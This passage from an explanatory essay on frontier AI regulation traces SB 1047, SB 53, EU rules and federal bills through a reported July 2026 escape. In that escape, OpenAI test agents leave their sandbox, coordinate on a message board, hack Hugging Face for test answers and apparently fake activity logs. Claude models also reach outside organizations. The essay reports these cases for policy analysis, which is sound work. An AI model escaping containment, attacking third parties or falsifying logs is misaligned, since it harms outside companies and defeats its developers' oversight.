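From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to have an independent auditor check its compliance every year and to publish an edited version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or a model acting without a user's request. The rule would have applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt, so the bill might have covered the escape of July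 2026.

The bill would have let the state's Attorney General sue over violations, so a developer that had met all its duties would have owed nothing under the bill even if its model did harm. Michigan Public (2024) described the bill more broadly, reporting that it would have made companies legally liable for harms caused by their models. For a violation that caused injury, damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $150 million, the penalty would be up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

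### The arguments and the veto

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic said, after amendments it had asked for, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. The bill would have required less than the license that Altman had recommended to the Senate 15 months earlier, so his testimony was a poor predictor of what OpenAI would accept.

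Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, objected that the bill regulated the development of a general technology when the harm came from people who misused it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, answered in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers build unsafe systems, nobody can enforce limits on what users or the systems themselves do with them. Ng's objection has some force when someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, but much less when a model escapes during a test, because there is no outside user to punish.

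Opponents also worried about small companies and about developers who publish their models for anyone to use. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a letter in which the startup investor Y Combinator and more than 140 startups called the compute threshold arbitrary. Few startups could spend $100 million on a training run, so the direct burden on them would have been small. They had more reason to fear that large companies would stop publishing models that startups relied on. Other critics thought the bill was too weak because developers would largely assess themselves.

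California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. But he said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that it might have to act alone.

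One of his objections suggests covering more models, and the other suggests covering fewer. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, argued that no regulation can reach small, specialized models, however dangerous they are. According to Legal Dive, Senator Wiener responded that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the governor announced on the day of the veto that leading figures in the field would help the state with its next steps. SB 53 kept the focus on developers and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticized. A forecaster who took the veto message literally would have expected a law about risky uses of AI, which might well have left out unreleased models.

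### How a threshold loses its purpose

Newsom's complaint about large and small models is an example of what the Institute for Law & AI calls governance misspecification, in which a rule's proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. A misspecified rule may cover too little, as Newsom feared with small models, or too much, as when a ban on vehicles in a park also keeps out electric wheelchairs.

Technical progress sometimes ruins a good rule. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, to keep other countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon became that fast. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and by the end of 2000 it was 85,000 million, over 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link cheap machines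 into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using this measure until 2006, although it had become a poor guide to what a foreign buyer could do.

SB 1047's dollar threshold could have gone wrong in a similar way. The projection that a $155 million training run would soon become much cheaper came from Scharre, who assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy would double every 2.1 years. After *t* years, the run would cost $155 million × 2^(−*t*/2.1). Developers were also learning to get the same performance from less computing, and Scharre assumed that the amount they needed would halve every 8.4 months. Applying both rates gives these figures:

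| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Cost of matching a 10²⁶ model from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | $155 million |
| 2026 | $80 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $11 million |
| 2028 | $41 million | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | $0.8 million |

On these assumptions, the cost of a 10²⁶ run would fall below $100 million around mid-2025, before the bill's first audits. From then on, the dollar test would set the effective limit, and by 2028 a developer could use 2.4 times the bill's computing threshold and still be exempt. The bill also raised its dollar limits with inflation each year, which would have widened the gap.

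Even without the dollar test, the compute threshold would have missed later models as capable as the 2024 one. By 2028 a developer could build such a model with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. An early version of SB 1047 tried to address this by also covering some models below the threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. *Boiler Wrecks* explains that these were models likely to perform as well as those above it. Legislators removed the clause after companies objected. The clause fit the bill's purpose better than the threshold alone, but it would have made it harder for developers to tell in advance whether the law applied.

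Prices may have fallen faster than Scharre projected. Mowshowitz predicted in August 2024 that 10²⁶ operations would probably cost less than $100 million by the end of the year. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

The most advanced models would probably have stayed within the bill for longer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that developers have increased the computing they use faster than its price has fallen, so training costs have gone up. The models that fell outside the bill would have been those that matched an earlier frontier. Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous the earlier models were. Scharre argues that if models trained with 10²⁶ operations proved dangerous, the threshold might have to come down as developers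 became more efficient. If they proved harmless, regulators who cared only about the frontier might have to raise it. In 2024 nobody knew whether lowering or raising the threshold would be right.

A fixed threshold also creates more work for regulators each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. For a law that instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But as the largest training run grew, such a law would stop covering new models equivalent to an older dangerous one.

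Even the count of operations is open to dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that regulators have no standard method for deciding which activities to include. A threshold based on training may also miss capabilities that developers add after the main training run, for example by linking the model to other models.

### What had become law by the end of 2024

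The European Union went further than the United States. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Neither the Act nor Biden's order specifically required developers to keep models in a sandbox during testing.

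| Expectation | Who proposed or adopted it | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards and bans for dangerous AI research | Yampolskiy, about 2012 | Not law |
| A halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Open letter, March 2023 | Not law |
| A license for frontier development | Altman and Matheny, 2023 | Not law |
| Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Required by the US executive order, which Trump revoked three weeks later |
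| A compute threshold | Biden, October 2023, and the European Union | In the US order at 10²⁶ operations and the EU Act at 10²⁵ |
| Compulsory risk assessment and testing | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Enacted in the European Union but not yet in effect |
| Safety levels | Anthropic, September 2023 | Voluntary |
| Yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down | California Legislature, August 2024 | Vetoed |

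## The laws of 2025 and 2026 and the first real escape

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to suggest a better way to regulate frontier AI. They published their final report in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach". Ten months after he signed it, models that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into another company's systems. A state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this.

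### The case for acting before harm

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models argued that governments need not wait for a disaster before acting, just as nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. The group also drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public, and on the early internet, whose designers made security choices that were later hard to undo. It recommended more disclosure by developers, checks by outsiders and a system for reporting incidents.

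Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, objected that the report's history was wrong. If so, the group chose poor examples, but its conclusion could still be right. Chlorofluorocarbons are a better example, because Molina and Rowland identified the danger 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The Red Flag Act supports the skeptics, since Parliament acted early against a harm that soon stopped mattering. The argument for acting early is strongest when people understand how the harm would happen. In 2025, nobody could explain the mechanism of a possible model escape as precisely as Molina and Rowland had explained ozone loss.

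### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 imposes some duties on every frontier developer and others only on large ones, meaning those with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the text in AGORA's archive, any frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model that covers, for example, the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the fines apply only to large ones, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not be fined.

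The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

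A large developer's safety framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. The company must follow its framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes voluntary promises binding, but the company still writes them and can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits.

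The law treats internal use similarly. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company may skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, if it has to report only what it assesses.

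A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
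2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

These categories can give odd results. If a model under test escapes and switches off the lights in a warehouse, and a worker trips and breaks her wrist, the developer has to report it under the third category. Suppose another model escapes and destroys $900 million worth of a bank's records without hurting anyone. The loss is below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, so the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category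 describes.

A report only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The public cannot obtain the report under California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without company names.

### The other laws in place by mid-2026

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble California's SB 53. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. New York's law, which does not take effect until January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. A forecaster who copied California's definition would therefore have correctly predicted the definitions in the next two states, just as one who copied Biden's compute threshold would have correctly predicted California's.

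California's SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so cities there cannot set their own rules for it, as Cambridge did for recombinant DNA in 1977. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's. Congress had not passed such a rule by the summer of 2026. A federal order in June 2026 provided for government testing of frontier models, but developers could choose whether to take part.

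The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The threshold for property damage is much lower than California's, but also much vaguer.

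### The escape of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. Hugging Face had stopped the attack without outside help, before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI.

OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that the agents had come from one of its own tests. To measure how well its models could hack, the company had turned off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and placed the models in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke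 in to get them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs of trouble back to May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, although they are supposed to work separately |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
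| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity shuts down an internal service, and OpenAI's security staff open an investigation |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |
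| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a press report that the models took 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also used four accounts on other online services. Nobody was injured, and although the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, OpenAI found no sign that they had reached its customers' data or much of Hugging Face's.

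Models had left sandboxes before. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to get out of an isolated system, and it did. The day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The July escape was the first to damage a company that had no part in the test.

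Other companies then had reason to check their own records. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and announced on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, explained the circumstances at the Assembly's August 10 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). An outside company running the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, so Claude had not broken out of a sandbox. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and the organizations had names much like those of the tests' made-up targets. Meta also disclosed that its AI systems had accessed outside companies' systems without permission.

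The Anthropic cases are less dramatic than OpenAI's but may be more useful for designing rules, because a containment rule that covered only models that break out of a sandbox would not apply to a model whose sandbox was never closed.

The public learned about the July escape because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the state had learned of the incidents through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty to report. If agents had reached a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, OpenAI might have been the only remaining source.

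### Whether California law required a report

In July, Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face breach against SB 53. They ruled out the law's first three categories because the breach had not caused the kind of harm those require. That left the fourth category, deception, which applies only if several conditions are all met.

A model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This might count as deception, or the agents might simply have used every means they could find to solve the problem. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation. According to Mission Local, they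 found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it considerably easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED took this to mean the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording seems to support them, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, not to find out whether models would deceive the company or attack an outsider.

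Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet would be the last, that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that can hack on its own could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in AI models also increase the damage they could do. The breach caused limited financial loss, far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. However, OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that current models make loss of control possible. The Attorney General could cite that statement in court, but OpenAI could answer that losing control of a model does not necessarily put 50 lives at risk.

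A report is unlikely when the law requires every condition to be met, even if the argument for each one is reasonable. Suppose a lawyer gives the argument for deception a 60 percent chance of succeeding in court, the narrow reading of the exception 80 percent, and the argument for increased risk 30 percent. If these are independent, the chance that all three succeed is about 14 percent. Arnold and Llerena also point out that it may take an investigation to learn whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has grown. A reporting law should produce that information, but this one requires it before the duty to report applies.

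At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the state had received any reports through its new online portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which condition it had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan listed what she understood the law to require, including harm to 50 people or $1 billion of damage. Neither of them mentioned deception, the only category that might have applied. The Assembly's background paper had also omitted it, summarizing the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage.

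Snow also spoke without some of the most relevant evidence. METR and Redwood Research published their evidence of faked logs 16 days later, and OpenAI's representative at the same hearing, John Lindsay, would not give a legal classification of the incident until the company had finished investigating. Snow's conclusion is probably still right because of the last condition.

The Anthropic incidents more clearly fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. Nobody was hurt, and Guru's account suggests that Claude used an open connection without deceiving Anthropic. She added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the duty would not have covered it. SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents with non-frontier models.

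The state would have learned little from a mandatory report on the July breach that it did not learn anyway. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it connected the agents to Hugging Face, its report would have been due on August 4. By then it had published two weeks of statements, with far more detail than SB 53 requires. Bauer-Kahan herself thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than a report under the law.

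A lower reporting threshold could have made more difference in May. If the law had required a report whenever a model reached the internet without permission, the 15-day reporting period would have started in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed that this had happened. The state would have heard by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. This assumes that the team would have recognized what it had seen. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A legal duty might have forced someone to pass the warning on, but employees can also overlook a duty to report.

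Voluntary disclosure has limits too. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the first signs had appeared in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem, which are among the things a regulator would most want to know.

### Whether European duties applied

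In Europe, whether the breach had to be reported depends largely on which of the two models one considers. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a think tank analysis, argues that the AI Act did not require a report. The Act excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and the reporting duty applies to developers of models already on the market. The model mainly responsible for the breach was internal.

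But GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and the exclusion for testing before release does not obviously protect a model that has already been released. In its August account, OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the research model but adds that agents using Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI informed the European AI Office, which enforces these rules.

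It remains unclear whether the harm was serious enough. OpenAI's later conduct does not settle this, because it treated two other incidents differently. The company filed a formal report after agents took over a German wiki in May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, though the agents stole nothing and nobody had shown measurable harm. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

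So European duties probably covered Sol's part in the July breach if the harm was serious, but probably did not cover the research model's. The duty would then depend on which models OpenAI happened to use in the test. If OpenAI had run the same test with the research model alone, Hugging Face could have suffered nearly the same attack, and OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

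The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, after the escape. By October it had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. A power to demand information can partly make up for a weak reporting duty, but only if the regulator already knows about the incident.

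### The argument over the vetoed bill

Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. He later told Mission Local he believed "this incident would have been covered by SB 1047" if Newsom had signed it.

Wiener is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 did not require deception or injury. But its test of increased risk is close to the condition that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to meet in SB 53. Under either law, OpenAI could have disputed that the risk had increased.

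It is more doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented the escape. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that the state could have started on mandatory audits and measures to prevent loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not applying its usual monitoring to these tests. In later trials, OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had already tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, which an audit could easily have missed too.

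The Office of Emergency Services responded in a statement to Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since an office concerned with catastrophes has little reason to hear about an AI company's stolen payroll records. But Wiener was complaining about something much narrower, an attack that the models themselves carried out after leaving the developer's control. Newsom's office added that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed, and Snow told legislators that his agency was still evaluating the thresholds.

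In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the escape that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks the federal government should do the regulating. The escape does little to refute that position, which doesn't depend on whether the danger is real, but it weakens the claim that the danger was hypothetical.

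### What the legislators foresaw

The California legislators who passed SB 53 foresaw loss of control, which the law's findings list as a possible catastrophic risk alongside hacking and biological attacks. They also understood that a model could be dangerous before its release, so they required summaries of the risks from internal use. They acted ten months before the escape, whereas Congress passed its first steamboat law after two decades of explosions.

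Lawmakers paid less attention to testing as a source of harm. SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it releases the model, so OpenAI would never have had to publish one on its research model. SB 53 also does not define internal use, so a company could argue that the term excludes a hacking test because the test is research.

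The exception for evaluations is sensible because companies might test less if they had to report every deception they provoked in a test. It works well as long as the test stays in the sandbox. In July the agents escaped the sandbox and harmed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the test.

SB 53 also deals poorly with small harms. The working group had argued for acting before a disaster, yet three of the law's four reporting categories apply only after someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. By the time an escape has killed or injured 50 people, the office will probably already know about it from the news. The legislators were willing to set a threshold below a billion dollars in another part of the law, which protects employees who report dangers. There, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes any property damage. This would not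 have covered the July escape, since nobody has reported that the agents took any weights.

Requiring reports of near misses was also an old idea. After 1852, steamboat engineers had to report dangerous damage even if nobody was hurt. California's legislators considered a similar requirement before narrowing SB 53's reporting categories, so the gap in the final law was partly a compromise. Someone who predicted the July escape in every detail could still have wrongly expected SB 53 to require a report.

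## Proposals made since the escape, August to December 2026

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would apply to models still inside a laboratory. Senators, companies and campaigners made more proposals over the next four months. By early December Congress had passed none of them. The proposals differ widely in what they would require of laboratories, and several would have made little difference in July, partly because their sponsors were concerned with other dangers.

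### Bills that existed before July

The oldest of the federal bills dates from September 29, 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed an AI licensing body in 2023, wanted the Energy Department to start a testing program within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's stated purpose, in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to collect evidence for later rules.

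A year later the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage such agents could do. Because the bill concerns testing before release, it might not have applied to OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release.

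Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It already included incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and independent organizations to check developers' work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. On June 25 another House bill proposed that developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous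 Activity* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of their draft on frontier models and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated July 22, so the sponsors had little time to change it after OpenAI's disclosure. Bullock, whose opinion had improved a great deal, calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, though he still thought it would be hard to pass.

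The FRONTIER Act takes much of its wording from California's SB 53, including the compute threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk. The main change is to the reporting threshold. California requires a report on loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, but the FRONTIER Act drops that condition. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after it had good reason to believe one had occurred, instead of California's 15 days.

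If OpenAI had enough information on July 20, when it linked its agents to the breach, its report would have been due on July 23. The fine is up to $1 million per day of violation, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. There is a good argument that the duty would have begun in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The bill doesn't define loss of control. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox has presumably escaped its developer's control, but it is less clear that Anthropic's models did, since they used a connection that someone had left open by mistake.

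The heavier duties depend on a company's size. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It counts as very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

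This partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argued that a law should select companies, for example by what they spend, rather than models by how much computing went into them. It pointed to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The FRONTIER Act uses both tests, so it would still miss an incident involving a model like o1-mini. The Commerce Department could raise the Act's compute threshold but not lower it.

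Very large developers would also need an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the company was managing catastrophic risk adequately, including the risk from internal use. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. An evaluator, like the auditors that SB 1047 would have required, might have noticed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before July.

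Under the July text, a company chooses and pays its own evaluator. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, warns about a similar arrangement in finance, where credit rating agencies gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid them. Steamboat inspectors who competed for fees had the same incentive to be lenient. In November, the sponsors added assigned evaluators, corrective orders and near-miss reporting to the bill. Evaluators have less to gain from leniency if companies cannot choose who examines them. Corrective orders would give the government a middle option between accepting a company's promises and shutting down its work.

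Evaluators with better incentives would still need methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, objects that the blueprint's evaluations, audits and comparable reports all depend on methods that do not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would face the same problem. The bill asks each license applicant to propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them up to date, which allows experimentation but could produce results that nobody can compare.

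None of these duties specifies how a laboratory must build a sandbox. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to add language on containment to the bill and wanted a committee to take it up in September. He was responding directly to the escape, whereas the bill's requirements for audits and incident reports date from the June draft.

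The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The restriction in the July text covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready. Its concern is reasonable because preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

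*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents an alternative that would let states set stricter rules. Jacobs, a California Democrat, published the outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, impose fines for violations, and create an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs cited models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, so the sponsors clearly had the July escape in mind. Most of the duties are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the wording.

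### Powers to stop a model

The other House bill of July 23 came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that developers of the most powerful models would need a "kill switch", a reliable way to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it. A company without a switch would pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order would pay up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

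California's SB 1047 had included a similar shutdown requirement in 2024. A shutdown switch would have been of limited use in July because OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it happened, when Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. Shutdown powers would be more useful if an escape continued after people discovered it and the model was still running on machines the developer controlled.

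The FRONTIER Act would also allow shutdowns, but with more limits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use for up to 45 days while the company contested the order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The July breach did far less damage, so the Secretary would have had to conclude that the same agents might soon cause much more.

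The federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. Officials have already used another means, export controls. In June the Commerce Department used them to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

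In September three senators were negotiating another bill: John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

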